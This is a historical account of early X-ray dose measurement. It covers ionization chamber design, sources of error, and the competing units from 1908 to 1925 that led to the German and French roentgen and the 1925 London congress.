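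A chamber holds less air on a warm day or when the barometer is low. At a temperature of $T$ kelvin and a pressure of $P$ millimetres of mercury, a volume $V$ in cubic centimetres contains

$$m = 0.001293\ V \times \frac{273.2}{T} \times \frac{P}{760}\ \text{grams}.$$

At 20 °C and 740 millimetres this is 9% less than under the standard conditions, so an uncorrected reading would be 9% too low.

The currents are very small. If a doctor gives 600 r in half an hour with a one-cubic-centimetre chamber in the beam, the current is about $1.1 \times 10^{-10}$ ampere, roughly a billionth of what a small torch bulb draws.

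### Collecting all the ions and nothing else

If the voltage across the chamber is low, the ions drift slowly, and many recombine with ions of the opposite charge before they reach an electrode. A higher voltage moves them faster, and the current rises until practically every ion arrives. After that, more voltage makes almost no difference to the current. Physicists call this steady value the saturation current. The National Bureau of Standards' *Design of Free-Air Ionization Chambers* (1957), a handbook for laboratories that wanted their own standard, gives a typical field of about 100 volts per centimetre between the plates.

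A chamber below saturation reads low, and the error is larger in a strong beam. The ions there are more crowded and recombine more often, so the chamber collects a smaller share of their charge. A clinic that checked such a meter in a weak beam would have underestimated its error in a strong one.

The charge also had to reach the electrometer from the chamber without gains or losses. A wire inside a hollow metal tube acts as an ionization chamber, so stray X-rays that strike it add to the reading. According to the National Bureau of Standards history, Iser Solomon in Paris filled the tube with sulphur, while the American physicists Hugo Fricke and Otto Glasser used ceresin, a mineral wax.

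Solid insulators also caused errors because they slowly absorb charge and later release it. The Freiburg gynaecologist Krönig and the physicist Friedrich described this in 1918. If a meter had stood uncharged for some time, its insulation absorbed part of the fresh charge during the treatment. This moved the pointer just as extra X-rays would have, so the patient received too small a dose.

Lauriston Taylor later avoided the problem at the bureau by keeping the wire close to zero volts. He connected the collecting electrode to one plate of a capacitor and adjusted the voltage on the other plate to cancel the incoming charge. A fine fibre in an electrometer showed whether the two balanced. The charge was then the capacitance multiplied by the change in voltage. With a capacitor of 100 picofarads, in the middle of the range he used, cancelling one esu of charge takes a change of 3.3 volts.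 The electrometer did not need calibrating because it only had to show zero reliably.

Taylor's wiring was ordinary car ignition cable, which worked well unless someone had bent it sharply just before a reading, which charged the rubber by friction. In his first arrangement the observer's head was close to the beam, and later measurements put the exposure there at about half a roentgen a day. Taylor considered this acceptable for the amount of work they did, but it was five times the limit his own committee set in 1934.

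### Electrons and the walls

Nearly all the ions come from the fast electron, so a chamber collects less charge if the electron hits a wall early. An electron of 50,000 electronvolts can travel about 4 centimetres in air, and it loses only about a seventh of its energy in the first centimetre. If it starts in a chamber one centimetre wide, it will usually reach the wall with most of its energy left.

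August Herweg demonstrated the loss in 1906 with a magnet. The magnetic field made electrons curl round inside his chamber instead of flying straight into its walls, and the ionization sometimes more than doubled. Hermann Holthusen later demonstrated the loss more simply, by making the chamber narrower while keeping its length and the beam the same. The reading fell, although the X-rays passed through just as much air.

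Harder rays made this worse, because they free faster electrons. In a 1920 patent, the German firm Siemens & Halske noted that electrons freed by the rays from a 260,000-volt tube travel up to 70 centimetres in air.

Walls also add electrons. X-rays knock electrons out of the wall as well as the air, and some of them enter the chamber and ionize the air inside. How many depends on what the wall consists of. For soft rays, the absorption in a given weight of material rises roughly as the cube of the atomic number, which is the number of protons in each atom. The atomic number of carbon is 6 and that of aluminium is 13. Air is a mixture, but it absorbs X-rays roughly as a single element of atomic number 7.8 would. Relative to the same weight of air, the absorption is then about

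$$\left(\frac{6}{7.8}\right)^3 \approx 0.46 \quad \text{for graphite}, \qquad \left(\frac{13}{7.8}\right)^3 \approx 4.6 \quad \text{for aluminium}.$$

In soft rays, a graphite wall supplies about half as many electrons as air would, and an aluminium wall supplies more than four times as many as air. In hard rays, which interact mostly by scattering, the difference largely disappears. A thin-walled aluminium chamber that is correct in a hard beam can therefore read much too high in a softer one.

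Commercial meters of the 1910s had both faults. The *Iontoquantimeter*, made by the German firm Reiniger, Gebbert & Schall, had a chamber of only one cubic centimetre, with a metal lining and walls of brass and 3 millimetres of lead. The lead kept out rays from unwanted directions. Krönig and Friedrich called the choice of materials a serious design fault.

Christen, who had worked out what pastilles measure, designed an absorber to sit on top of the chamber and correct for the hardness of the rays. Hard rays ionize air less than soft ones do, but more of them pass through an absorber. The absorber's shape was meant to make these two effects cancel. The idea was clever, but he named no suitable material, and little came of it during the war.

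Holthusen instead specified that a correct chamber must collect every ion, be large enough that electrons from the air never reach the walls, and count only electrons that came from air.

### The free-air chamber

A free-air chamber meets these demands by keeping solid parts away from the beam. Holthusen's was a cylinder 20 centimetres across and 25 long, with a thin aluminium rod as the inner electrode and windows of waxed paper. The chamber held nearly 8 litres of air, although the unit refers to a single cubic centimetre. The beam passed between the rod and the outer wall without touching either. He thought the chamber was large enough for rays with a half-value layer of up to 15 millimetres of aluminium.

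The later American and British standards used flat plates. The X-rays enter a lead-shielded box through a round hole about a centimetre across and pass midway between two parallel plates. One plate carries the high voltage. The other has three parts in a row, and only the middle one, the collector, connects to the electrometer. The guard plates on either side have the same voltage as the collector and keep the electric field straight, so the collector gathers ions from a slice of air exactly as long as itself.

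If the gap between the plates is wide enough, electrons that fly sideways out of the beam lose all their energy within the slice of air whose ions reach the collector. Electrons that fly forwards leave the slice, and the collector misses the ions they produce beyond it. But electrons from air nearer the tube also enter the slice and produce ions there. If the beam has already crossed enough air, these gains match the losses. The National Bureau of Standards handbook calls this balance electronic equilibrium. It allows a physicist to measure the charge due to a known mass of air without tracking individual electrons.

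The volume of air that counts is the area of the hole multiplied by the length of the collector. With a hole 1 centimetre across and a collector 10 centimetres long,

$$V = \pi \times 0.5^2 \times 10 \approx 7.85\ \text{cm}^3,$$

so one roentgen produces about 7.85 esu, before any correction for temperature and pressure. The beam widens after the hole, but its intensity falls in the same proportion, so the total ionization along each centimetre stays the same. The chamber therefore gives the exposure at the hole. An error of 1% in the hole's diameter changes the result by 2%.

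Air between the hole and the collector absorbs some of the beam, so the reading must be corrected. Day (1948), in *Thimble-Chamber Calibration on Soft X-rays*, used a chamber with 21 centimetres of air there. The correction was about 0.5% for rays produced at 200,000 volts, but 33% at 10,000 volts.

Poor chamber geometry led to inaccurate readings. William Duane's free-air chamber at Harvard University read 10 to 15% low, which Taylor attributed to inadequate design. Too narrow a gap would have that effect, though Taylor did not say which flaw was responsible. He also criticised the chamber's large rectangular opening for making the results uncertain in several ways. Hermann Behnken in Berlin, Glasser and others used narrow round beams instead.

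None of these instruments could be used on a patient. The beam had to pass through the middle of a large shielded box, which measured the rays from the tube but not the scatter from the patient's body. Taylor made the chamber portable by surrounding the space between the plates with fine aluminium wires, whose voltages fell in steps from one plate to the other. The wires kept the electric field straight, so he could use smaller plates and bring the lead shielding closer. Most dimensions shrank to a third or a quarter, and a person could move the chamber with one hand. About 25 years later, researchers at the bureau found that it read some 2% low at 200,000 volts.

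### Compressed air

Electrons travel a shorter distance in denser air. If the pressure is six times as high, a path of 70 centimetres shrinks to less than 12. Siemens & Halske used this in its 1920 patent for a chamber that gave correct readings in hard beams but was small enough to handle. The user would set the pressure to suit the rays.

Behnken built the German standard on the same principle. His chamber held air at about 6 atmospheres and had a collecting electrode between two guard electrodes. Graphite-coated paper lined the inside, and he calculated that scattering from it changed the reading by less than 0.5%. He found that a pressure of 8 atmospheres gave correct results for hard rays but was too high for very soft ones, because the compressed air absorbed so much of the beam that its intensity was no longer uniform through the chamber.

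In 1924 he concluded that he had examined every influence that mattered and that the chamber could measure such X-rays in absolute terms, but he had missed columnar recombination. A fast electron leaves its ions in a thin trail, and at six times the density they lie six times closer together, so many recombine within the trail before the field can separate them. According to the National Bureau of Standards history, this made his readings up to 15% too low.

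Behnken had checked for saturation by plotting the current against the voltage at several pressures and marking where he thought each curve became level. But when ions recombine in a dense trail, the current can rise so slowly with voltage that it looks steady before all the charge is being collected. Taylor admitted that he had not thought of the problem either until he worked with a larger pressure chamber in the mid-1930s.

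The mistake could have had consequences in the clinic. If a laboratory had set a doctor's meter by a standard that read 15% low, a reading of 600 would have meant a true exposure of about 700. By 1931 Behnken had replaced the pressure chamber with a cylinder at ordinary pressure, about 30 centimetres across and 60 long. This was a sensible choice for a laboratory, which could accommodate a 42-litre chamber despite the inconvenience.

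### Küstner's standard instrument

Hans Küstner, the Göttingen physicist who surveyed skin doses, wanted a dependable instrument for calibrating the small chambers used in clinics, because their sensitivity drifted from month to month. Clinics that had calibrated their meters against the same instrument could then compare doses.

His version of 1924 put a carbon cylinder, an electrometer and a battery in one screened wooden box. In 1925 he added a radioactive source for checking the chamber. The version of 1926 had a barrel-shaped chamber, 30 centimetres long and 15 across, with graphite on the inside and an electrode of thin aluminium wire. The user screwed a small radium source into a holder beneath the chamber and timed how long its rays took to move the electrometer's pointer over a fixed distance. The user then put the radium back in its lead container and timed the X-ray beam in the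 same way. The output of the X-ray machine, in German R per minute, was

$$D = K \times \frac{\text{seconds with radium}}{\text{seconds with X-rays}},$$

where $K$ was a constant supplied with each instrument. If the radium took 90 seconds and the X-rays 15, the output was $6K$.

Comparing the two times removed several errors. On a day of high pressure, the denser air made both measurements quicker, so the ratio hardly changed. The ratio also hardly changed if the electrometer became less sensitive. The radium was very steady, losing only about 0.04% of its strength in a year.

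Küstner's instrument could keep a unit constant and carry it to other places, but it could not establish one, because $K$ had to be determined by comparing the instrument with a chamber that realised the unit. It measured a machine's output at one point in a beam with no patient in it, so the doctor still needed a small chamber, or a table of corrections for scatter, to find out what reached the patient's skin.

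### Thimble chambers with walls like air

Doctors wanted a chamber about the size and shape of a thimble that they could lay on the skin or put into a body cavity. In a chamber that small, fast electrons inevitably hit the walls. The solution was to make walls that replaced the lost electrons in the right proportion.

In a small pocket within a large volume of air, electrons that start in the pocket leave before they have used up their energy, but others entering from the surrounding air make up the loss. If the surrounding air were compressed into a solid, each electron would pass the same number of atoms over a shorter distance, so the same electrons would still enter the pocket. If the solid were a thousand times as dense as air, a wall 0.7 millimetres thick could replace 70 centimetres of air. A small chamber with such a wall collects the same charge per gram of air as a large free-air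 chamber.

Krönig and Friedrich came close to this during the First World War. One of their chambers had a volume of about 1.5 cubic centimetres and a buffalo-horn wall 0.8 millimetres thick, with graphite on the inside and a graphite rod as the electrode. They did not mind that the graphite added electrons, because they expected the number of added electrons to vary with the hardness of the X-rays in the same way as absorption in living tissue.

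Some researchers wanted a meter whose readings followed the biological effect of X-rays, and others soon reported that a horn chamber with graphite did this quite well. The claim was hard to verify because they had no precise definition of the biological effect. Experimenters also tried ivory, celluloid, gelatine, shellac, wood and cardboard.

In the early 1920s, chamber designers switched from imitating tissue to imitating air. Fricke and Glasser described a small chamber in 1924 whose materials had the same effective atomic number as air. Air was a better target because a physicist could test the match by putting an air-wall chamber and a free-air chamber in the same beam. If their readings agreed for soft, medium and hard rays, the wall imitated air correctly.

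Impurities could easily spoil the match between wall and air. By the cube rule, replacing 1% of an air-like wall with iron (atomic number 26) would raise the wall's absorption of soft rays by more than a third. The American standardization committee warned in 1926 that the value of horn, ivory, graphite and similar materials depended largely on their purity and on how far their effective atomic number differed from that of air.

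Even a good wall works only over a limited range of X-ray energies, because it has to be thick enough to supply the electrons but thin enough to let the X-rays in. Day measured these limits on a commercial thimble chamber with a Bakelite wall 0.6 millimetres thick. He measured each beam with the free-air chamber, then put the thimble where that chamber's entrance hole had been. His X-ray tube had a beryllium window, which lets out very soft rays that a glass tube would mostly absorb.

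| Tube voltage | Added filter | True exposure divided by reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | None | 2.3 |
| 50,000 | None | 1.60 |
| 50,000 | 1 mm aluminium | 1.08 |
| 100,000 | None | 1.52 |
| 100,000 | 1 mm aluminium | 1.03 |
| 50,000 to 200,000 | 0.22 mm copper | 0.98 to 1.02 |

The thimble chamber was accurate enough for any doctor when used with filtered beams like those for deep tumours, but with unfiltered soft rays a patient could receive more than twice the dose it showed. Day wrote that many users were measuring such soft beams with no reasonable idea of the error.

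X-ray tubes in the 1920s had glass walls, so their rays were not typically as soft as the softest in the table. But chambers of that decade also needed different corrections for different beams. Behnken tested a small Siemens & Halske chamber and drew a chart from which the user could look up the dose rate for each scale reading and filter thickness. The chart was useful, but it added a step at which the doctor could misread a number.

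### Measuring on the patient

Krönig and Friedrich made a chamber with aluminium walls 2 millimetres thick for measurements inside the body. Aluminium was sturdier than horn but added more electrons. For measurements on the surface, they used walls a tenth of a millimetre thick. They used a zinc tank of water 35 centimetres across to estimate the dose in parts of a patient that no chamber could reach. The chamber sat in a slide at the side of the tank and clicked into place at each centimetre, down to a depth of 10 centimetres. A tank of water is not shaped like a patient, and the doctor Lothar Heidenhain wrote in 1920 that such measurements were only estimates.

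In 1923, Wilhelm Hammer, a Freiburg physicist, made the thimble chamber much easier to use. In his meter, the charge on a metal plate pushed away a thin strip of metal. As X-rays drained the charge, the strip moved back until it touched a contact. The contact recharged the plate and advanced a counter by one step. Seven steps made one esu. The doctor could set the meter to ring a bell or switch off the tube at the prescribed dose. If the tube weakened during treatment, the session lasted longer, as with a pastille.

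Opinions differed on where the chamber should go. Portmann, who like Glasser worked at the Cleveland Clinic, preferred to lay a small air-wall chamber on the patient. Its reading included the radiation that the body scattered back, whatever the voltage, filter, distance or field size. A large chamber under the filter registered only the radiation from the tube, so the doctor had to add the scatter from a table or measurements on a model. Portmann objected that no patient scatters like "a box of wax". But he conceded that the errors of this indirect method probably had little effect on the results of treatment, and that the method was much better than not measuring.

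A chamber under the filter could stay there during every treatment and immediately show any change in output. The American committee recommended this in 1926, with a galvanometer or electroscope placed where the operator could easily read it. Portmann replied that a small chamber could do the same.

Doctors had to trust that the chamber had not changed. They often used it to decide whether a tube needed adjusting, so a chamber that had lost sensitivity could lead them to turn up a tube that was working properly. They could not use the tube to test the chamber, because the tube's dose varied too. Küstner found that changes in the mains voltage and running conditions could alter it by nearly 100%.

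Radium provided an independent check on the meter. In the discussion of the committee's report, reprinted in the National Bureau of Standards history, Leo Pariseau of Montreal described Solomon's method. Solomon put a block of lead over the chamber and hung 10 or 20 milligrams of radium at a fixed distance from it. If the pointer fell at its usual rate, the meter was working properly. Pariseau said that the result "means nothing as a true physical unit", but he thought it was a very good check.

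## Rival ionization units, 1908 to 1925

By the early 1920s most physicists who worked on X-ray dose wanted to measure it by the charge that X-rays free in air. They had not agreed on how much charge made one unit or on the air in which to measure it, and some preferred to define the unit using a piece of radium. Between 1908 and 1924 they proposed at least seven ionization units. Two were both called R, although one was more than twice as large as the other.

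At first physicists used no unit and timed how long an electrometer's pointer took to cross part of its scale. This let them compare beams measured with the same instrument, but not readings from different instruments. In 1906 the French doctor Joseph Belot suggested that X-ray therapists adopt the kind of apparatus Marie and Pierre Curie used to measure radium. He wrote that it would give them a unit, X, based on the centimetre, gram and second, but he did not explain how.

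### From Villard's unit to Friedrich's e

In 1908, Villard suggested a unit defined as the quantity of X-rays that frees one electrostatic unit of charge per cubic centimetre of air at normal temperature and pressure. He considered it more logical than Holzknecht's H, in which he had marked the scale of his own meter. The dose indicated by each swing of that meter's pointer depended on the meter's electrical capacity and the dimensions of its box.

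Villard gave this definition on the last page of his article in the *Archives d'électricité médicale*, a Bordeaux journal, though some encyclopedias mistakenly credit it to the American Roentgen Ray Society. An American committee also credited Villard in its 1926 report, which is reprinted in the National Bureau of Standards history.

Villard's unit needed no skin, salt or painted card, so any laboratory could in principle reproduce it from his one-sentence definition. But he did not describe the chamber, specify the voltage, or set any condition about fast electrons that hit a wall before they finish ionizing the air. A physicist with a small metal box and another with a large free-air chamber could both have believed they were using his unit, yet they would have got very different figures from the same beam.

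Szilard, whose meter went on sale in Germany in 1913, instead took as his basic unit the radiation energy that produces one ion in air under normal conditions. This was far too small to use, so in 1910 he introduced the megaion, which was a million times larger. For the German market he multiplied it by a million again to get the megamegaion, or $10^{12}$ ions.

No meter of the time could count ions one by one. Szilard's measured a charge, and he had to divide it by the charge of a single ion, which he took to be $3.4 \times 10^{-10}$ esu. On that figure a megamegaion is 340 esu. The modern value is $4.8 \times 10^{-10}$, which makes it 480. When one of his meters had collected 340 esu and showed one megamegaion, the true number of ions was therefore

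$$\frac{340}{4.8 \times 10^{-10}} \approx 0.71 \times 10^{12}.$$

Doctors with Szilard's meters could still compare readings, since all the meters used the same conversion factor. But the unit was meant to give the number of ions, and that number was wrong by nearly 30%. Villard had avoided this problem by defining his unit in terms of charge, without converting it to a number of ions.

The definition of the megamegaion also didn't specify a volume. Szilard's chamber held one cubic centimetre, so a reading of one megamegaion meant 340 esu per cubic centimetre, a little over half of the 600 R that Grebe and Martius later proposed as a skin dose. The unit was a convenient size for clinical use, but a larger chamber would have collected more ions in the same beam. It appeared in several articles, but hardly any doctors reported using it.

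Duane presented his ionization measurements to the American Roentgen Ray Society in Cleveland in 1914. He had worked in Paris from 1907 to 1913 and may well have known Villard's proposal. The usual wording of his unit, E, comes from a 1922 paper, and he may have added some of its conditions after 1914. One E is an ionization current of one electrostatic unit per cubic centimetre of air. The rays must not strike the electrodes, and the air must absorb all the secondary radiation from its own molecules.

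Duane's definition thus included the main requirements of a free-air chamber. But he defined E as a current, so it measured how fast the radiation arrived, and the doctor had to multiply it by the exposure time to get the dose. A third of an E for half an hour (1,800 seconds), for instance, gave a dose of 600 esu per cubic centimetre. Duane did not specify the temperature or pressure of the air.

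Krönig and Friedrich had been working on the same problem in Freiburg, but the war delayed their book until 1918. They knew of the megamegaion but decided against using it. They wrote that there were already plenty of units and that they did not want to introduce another name. They borrowed the letter e from Kohlrausch, the standard German physics handbook, where it stood for electric charge. They defined a dose of one e as the amount of radiation that transports one electrostatic unit of charge in one cubic centimetre of air at saturation current.

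Specifying saturation improved the definition by ruling out readings from chambers that lost ions to recombination. But the definition still did not account for the electrons' range. Küstner, the Göttingen physicist, later objected that with a chamber of only one cubic centimetre, most of what happens takes place in the surrounding air. The definition also did not fix the density of the air. Two clinics following it, one at 15 °C and 770 millimetres of mercury and the other at 25 °C and 720 millimetres, would have reported doses 11% apart for identical beams.

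### The German R

During the war, the German Röntgen Society tried to bring order to X-ray dosage by appointing a commission to compare dose meters. Its members included Holzknecht, Christen and Fürstenau, who had all designed meters of their own. The commission's reports were mostly statements in which each member recommended his own approach. The members also did not share a definition of "dose", so comparing their instruments could hardly have settled anything.

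More physicists moved into the field after the war. In 1923 Küstner suggested that, until somebody found a better unit, users could take the sensitivity of his standard instrument at each wavelength as the unit. But this would have defined the unit by the readings of a single apparatus in Göttingen, so nobody could have discovered that the apparatus was wrong.

On 7 November 1923 the Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt, the national standards laboratory in Berlin, published a notice in the leading German X-ray journal outlining a unit and the apparatus for realising it, a compressed-air chamber that Behnken had built. Behnken considered Friedrich's unit, e, an important step but criticised it for ignoring the density of the air. He defined his own unit as the amount of radiation that produces one electrostatic unit of charge in one cubic centimetre of air at 18 °C and 760 millimetres of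 mercury. He also required that the current be at saturation, that the electrons freed in the air use their full ionizing power there, and that the chamber walls contribute nothing.

| Unit | Amount | Air | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villard, 1908 | 1 esu per cm³ | "Normal" temperature and pressure | None |
| Szilard's megamegaion | $10^{12}$ ions | "Normal" conditions | None |
| Duane's E | 1 esu per second per cm³ | Not given | Rays miss the electrodes; air absorbs all secondary radiation |
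| Krönig and Friedrich's e | 1 esu in 1 cm³ | Not given | Saturation current |
| Behnken's unit, later R | 1 esu in 1 cm³ | 18 °C, 760 mm | Saturation current; full use of electrons; no wall effect |

A cubic centimetre of air weighs about 0.00121 grams at 18 °C and 0.00129 grams at 0 °C. If Villard's "normal" temperature was 0 °C, its usual meaning in physics, Behnken's unit represents 6.6% more radiation than Villard's.

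Separating the unit from the apparatus proved useful sooner than Behnken expected. When his chamber turned out to read low, he could replace it and keep the unit, which Küstner's stopgap would not have allowed.

Behnken at first kept Friedrich's letter "e" for his unit. Röntgen had died in February 1923, and it was natural to name a new unit after him, though it is no longer clear who thought of it first. By early 1924 Küstner was writing "R" for the unit that Behnken still wrote as "e". Küstner had by then given up his own plans for a unit. He wrote that Behnken had met the need for one that was sharply defined, measurable and practical.

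The German Röntgen Society took up the matter at its congress in April 1924. Küstner spoke first, on what he already called Behnken's unit. Behnken then presented a wording agreed with the society's standardization commission. It was nearly the same as in the notice, but named the unit "Röntgen" and gave it the symbol R. The society voted unanimously to adopt it and to use it in publications from then on.

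The evidence for the vote comes from a congress report in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*. The society's printed proceedings contain Behnken's talk but no resolution, and its minutes no longer exist. There is little reason to doubt the vote, since everyone afterwards behaved as if it had happened. Fricke and Glasser, working in the United States, wrote in 1925 that they accepted the German R because no X-ray society had officially recognized any other unit.

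German doctors went on prescribing in HED alongside R after the vote. American usage was also loose. Arthur Erskine, an Iowa radiologist on the American standardization committee, told his colleagues that they could use the e or the R, "which is the same thing". The two units differed because Friedrich's e had no fixed air density, but in an ordinary room the difference was a few per cent, less than the errors of the chambers then in use.

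### Solomon's radium unit

Solomon, who worked under the radiologist Antoine Béclère at the Hôpital Saint-Antoine in Paris, defined a unit by comparison with radium. One R was the quantity of X-rays that produced the same ionization as one gram of radium did in one second. The American committee dated the unit to 1920, but the printed definition that historians cite is from 1921. He stated the conditions only in a 1925 article. The radium had to be 2 centimetres from the ionization chamber, behind half a millimetre of platinum.

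Edwin Ernst, the American committee's chairman, seems to have thought that Solomon's method needed a whole gram of radium, which cost about $70,000 in the 1910s and early 1920s, according to the National Bureau of Standards history. Pariseau, who had watched Solomon at work in Liège, corrected him, explaining that Solomon used only 10 or 20 milligrams and calculated the effect of a gram. Twenty milligrams cost about $1,400 at that price, and many hospitals already owned that much for treating cancer.

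As with Küstner's instrument, the doctor only has to compare two timings. Twenty milligrams is a fiftieth of a gram, so it produces one French R in 50 seconds. If it takes 100 seconds to drive the electroscope's pointer across ten divisions, those ten divisions are worth 2 French R. An X-ray beam that moves the pointer over the same divisions in 4 seconds is therefore delivering half an R a second, or 30 a minute.

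Radium also had the advantage of an international standard. A congress in Brussels in 1910 led Marie Curie to prepare 21.9 milligrams of pure radium chloride in a thin glass tube, which the International Bureau of Weights and Measures kept at Sèvres, near Paris. By the end of 1913 the British and American national laboratories had standards of 16.08 and 20.28 milligrams and were comparing commercial preparations with them. A hospital could therefore buy radium with a certified content at a time when no laboratory could certify an X-ray dose.

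As a physical unit, though, the French R was poor. Radium's rays spread out from the source, and at 2 centimetres a small change in distance matters a great deal. An error of one millimetre changes the intensity by 10%. H. J. Ullmann, a Californian radiologist, asked Pariseau whether Solomon measured the 2 centimetres from the edge of the chamber or from its centre. Pariseau first answered that it was apparently from axis to axis. When Ullmann repeated the question, he said it was from the wall. For a chamber one centimetre across, the centre is 2.5 centimetres from the radium on the second reading and 2 on the first. By the inverse-square law the two readings differ by a factor of

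$$\left(\frac{2.5}{2}\right)^2 \approx 1.56.$$

An eyewitness who admired the method gave two different distances between the radium and the chamber, and the resulting units differed by more than half. Even with the distance settled, the near side of such a chamber receives more than twice as much radiation as the far side, so a chamber of another size or shape would register a different average. A physicist who wanted to reproduce the French R exactly therefore had to copy Solomon's chamber as well as his radium.

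### What the war did

After his first publication, Solomon discovered that two physicists at the Veifa works in Frankfurt, Bruno Winawer and S. Sachs, had also based a unit on a gram of radium. They had published it in 1915, when few people in Paris were reading German journals. They compared the ions that each kind of radiation would produce if the air absorbed it completely, so their unit expressed the whole energy of a beam, whereas Solomon's expressed the effect in a small chamber. They argued, as Solomon's supporters did later, that radium hardly changes and that most institutes had some. Few clinics employed a physicist who could do the conversions, and the proposal attracted little attention in Germany either.

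In 1926 Behnken wrote that Solomon's proposal had been almost unknown in Germany, which after the war had practically no access to foreign literature, least of all French. The proposal therefore could not influence the German work. The German Röntgen Society adopted the name roentgen and the symbol R about three years after Solomon had published them for a different unit. It is harder to tell how much European doctors knew of the talk Duane gave in 1914, the year the war began.

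Solomon wanted a unit that a hospital could check with what it already had, while Behnken wanted one that a laboratory could derive from the properties of air. If scientists on the two sides had read each other's papers, they might still have disagreed, but they would probably have chosen different names for their units.

### Why 2.25 to 1 could not always hold

Users of the two units soon worked out that one German R equalled 2.25 French R. The skin dose of 600 German R was therefore 1,350 French R. A doctor who read "1,350 R" in a Paris article and gave 1,350 German R would have delivered 2.25 times the skin dose.

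The conversion factor was also easy to apply backwards. The American committee wrote that the French unit compared with the German "as 2.25 is to 1", which suggests that the French unit was larger, though the committee's next sentence corrected that impression. Anyone who multiplied by 2.25 instead of dividing was wrong by a factor of $2.25^2$, or about five.

Careful doctors could avoid both mistakes, but the rate itself was unreliable. Let $q(h)$ be the charge that a chamber collects for each German R of X-rays of hardness $h$, and $q_{\text{Ra}}$ the charge it collects in one second from the gram of radium. Then

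$$\text{French R per German R} = \frac{q(h)}{q_{\text{Ra}}}.$$

For a given chamber, $q_{\text{Ra}}$ is fixed because radium always emits the same mixture of rays, so the rate is constant only if $q(h)$ is the same at every hardness. That requires a chamber whose walls behave exactly like air.

Solomon's chamber was of graphite. In soft rays graphite supplies only about 0.46 times as many electrons as air, but in hard rays about as many. Take a chamber so small that nearly all its ionization comes from wall electrons, and suppose that the rate of 2.25 is correct for a hard beam. In a very soft beam the rate would then be

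$$0.46 \times 2.25 \approx 1.0.$$

A doctor who measured 1,350 French R in that soft beam would convert it to 600 German R, although the patient had received about 1,300 German R. This is an extreme case, and the filtered beams used on deep tumours would have given a ratio much closer to 2.25 French R per German R. The error is still worrying because it understates the dose, and soft rays deposit most of their energy in the skin.

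The radium measurement was no more reliable. Gamma rays free faster electrons than X-rays do, so a chamber wall thick enough to replace the electrons lost in an X-ray beam may be too thin for radium. Two chambers that agreed on X-rays could therefore give different values of $q_{\text{Ra}}$, and so different conversion factors.

The American committee knew of the problem with hardness. After quoting the rate, it added that "this ratio changes with different wave lengths", but gave no figures. The question stayed open for years. Taylor (1958), in *History of ICRU*, records that a later international subcommittee, which included Friedrich and Solomon, had to study how X-ray and gamma-ray dosage were related.

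### Who could realise a unit in 1925

A definition is of little use to a clinic until a laboratory can produce the unit and use it to calibrate other people's meters. According to Taylor's survey in the National Bureau of Standards history, only Berlin had a national standard for X-rays based on ionization in 1925.

Britain's National Physical Laboratory had been certifying radium since 1913 but was still calibrating with colour pastilles. The British Institute of Radiology's *Achievements of BIR* dates the British X-ray Units Committee, a joint committee with the Physical Society that brought physicists and doctors together, to 1923. A national standard based on ionization came later.

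France had no national laboratory for the work, so Solomon did it at his hospital. His standard was a thimble chamber and a gold-leaf electroscope, which he calibrated with 20 milligrams of radium in a thin platinum capsule. In practice, the French R was the response of that particular chamber.

In the United States the best-known standard was Duane's free-air chamber at Harvard. Both it and Behnken's chamber in Berlin read too low, by up to 15%, for unrelated reasons. If Duane and Behnken had measured the same beam, their results might have agreed closely, and they might have taken this as proof that both were right. Other Americans were also building chambers, including Beets and Arens, who in 1923 described one with two parallel circular plates and only air in the path of the filtered beam.

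The US Bureau of Standards had no X-ray standard. It had a gold-leaf electroscope for certifying radium and an X-ray machine bought in 1917 to test protective materials. Some of the glass that suppliers sent in as lead glass was ordinary window glass. Franklin Hunt, who ran this work in the early 1920s, could use the machine up to about 140,000 volts. For higher voltages he had to borrow the treatment apparatus at Walter Reed, the army hospital nearby.

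By the time of the committee's report, the bureau had bought a modern treatment machine but lacked the money for chambers and staff. Ernst hoped its physicists would one day take portable standards to hospitals, test each doctor's machine, and perhaps issue certificates, which he thought could be valuable in a lawsuit. William Chamberlain, a San Francisco radiologist on the committee, explained that the government was saving money and let the bureau continue old work, such as measuring electric lamps, but not begin anything new. Chamberlain had raised this with Herbert Hoover, who oversaw the bureau's budget as Secretary of Commerce. Hoover told him he would welcome as many letters as radiologists cared to send.

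## From London 1925 to Stockholm 1928: how the roentgen was agreed

The idea of an international committee on X-ray units was twenty years old when the Americans began writing to Hoover. Lindell (2019), in *Pandora's Box*, a history of radiation and radiation protection, traces the idea to a 1905 congress in Berlin. The delegates thought it was too early for a committee and agreed only to follow the matter.

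By 1924 international agreement had become more urgent, because France and Germany each had a unit called R and other countries were preparing their own national standards. At the end of his talk presenting the German R, Behnken named international standardization as the next goal and said that the technical conditions for it now existed.

### The London congress

The first International Congress of Radiology met in London from 1 to 4 July 1925. *Setting Radiation Protection Standards* (2024) puts the attendance at almost 500. Most earlier meetings had been local or regional because international travel was difficult, according to ISHRAD (2025), a society for the history of radiology. The first scientific session dealt almost entirely with units and standards.

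The opening speaker was William Henry Bragg, chair of the British X-ray Units Committee, who had shared the 1915 Nobel Prize in Physics with his son for studying crystals with X-rays. Gleßmer-Junike (2015) quotes his speech at length in *X-Strahlen, Radiometer und Hauteinheitsdosis*, a history of early X-ray measurement. Bragg divided the problem into three tasks for different people. Defining a unit was "a matter of physics pure and simple". Building a standard apparatus, against which others could compare their instruments, was a job for physicists who had worked with X-rays and understood their medical use. Finding out how readings related to results in patients was "entirely a hospital matter".

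Much of the earlier trouble had come from combining these tasks. The HED used a patient's skin both to define the unit and to show the effect of treatment. Solomon's French R was hard to separate from the chamber in which he measured it. Under Bragg's scheme, a laboratory could correct a faulty standard without changing the unit, and hospitals could revise what they considered a safe dose without changing either.

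Antoine Béclère, the Paris radiologist for whom Solomon worked, spoke for many doctors when he said that the precision they needed was "essentially a practical precision". They wanted to be able to repeat a treatment, which meant knowing the quantity and quality of the radiation. He considered this modest aim much more important to physicians than the physicists' aim of finding the energy absorbed in a cubic centimetre of some substance. He said physicists would never be able to tell doctors how much energy each living cell absorbed, or how much of it turned into a biological reaction.

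Béclère was right that a doctor can repeat a treatment without knowing the absorbed energy, as long as the two clinics' meters agree and the rays have the same hardness. But this didn't favour a unit based on radium over one based on air, because either would work if it gave the same reading everywhere. He also pointed out that the existing ionization meters needed further standardization, which applied equally to Solomon's chamber and Behnken's.

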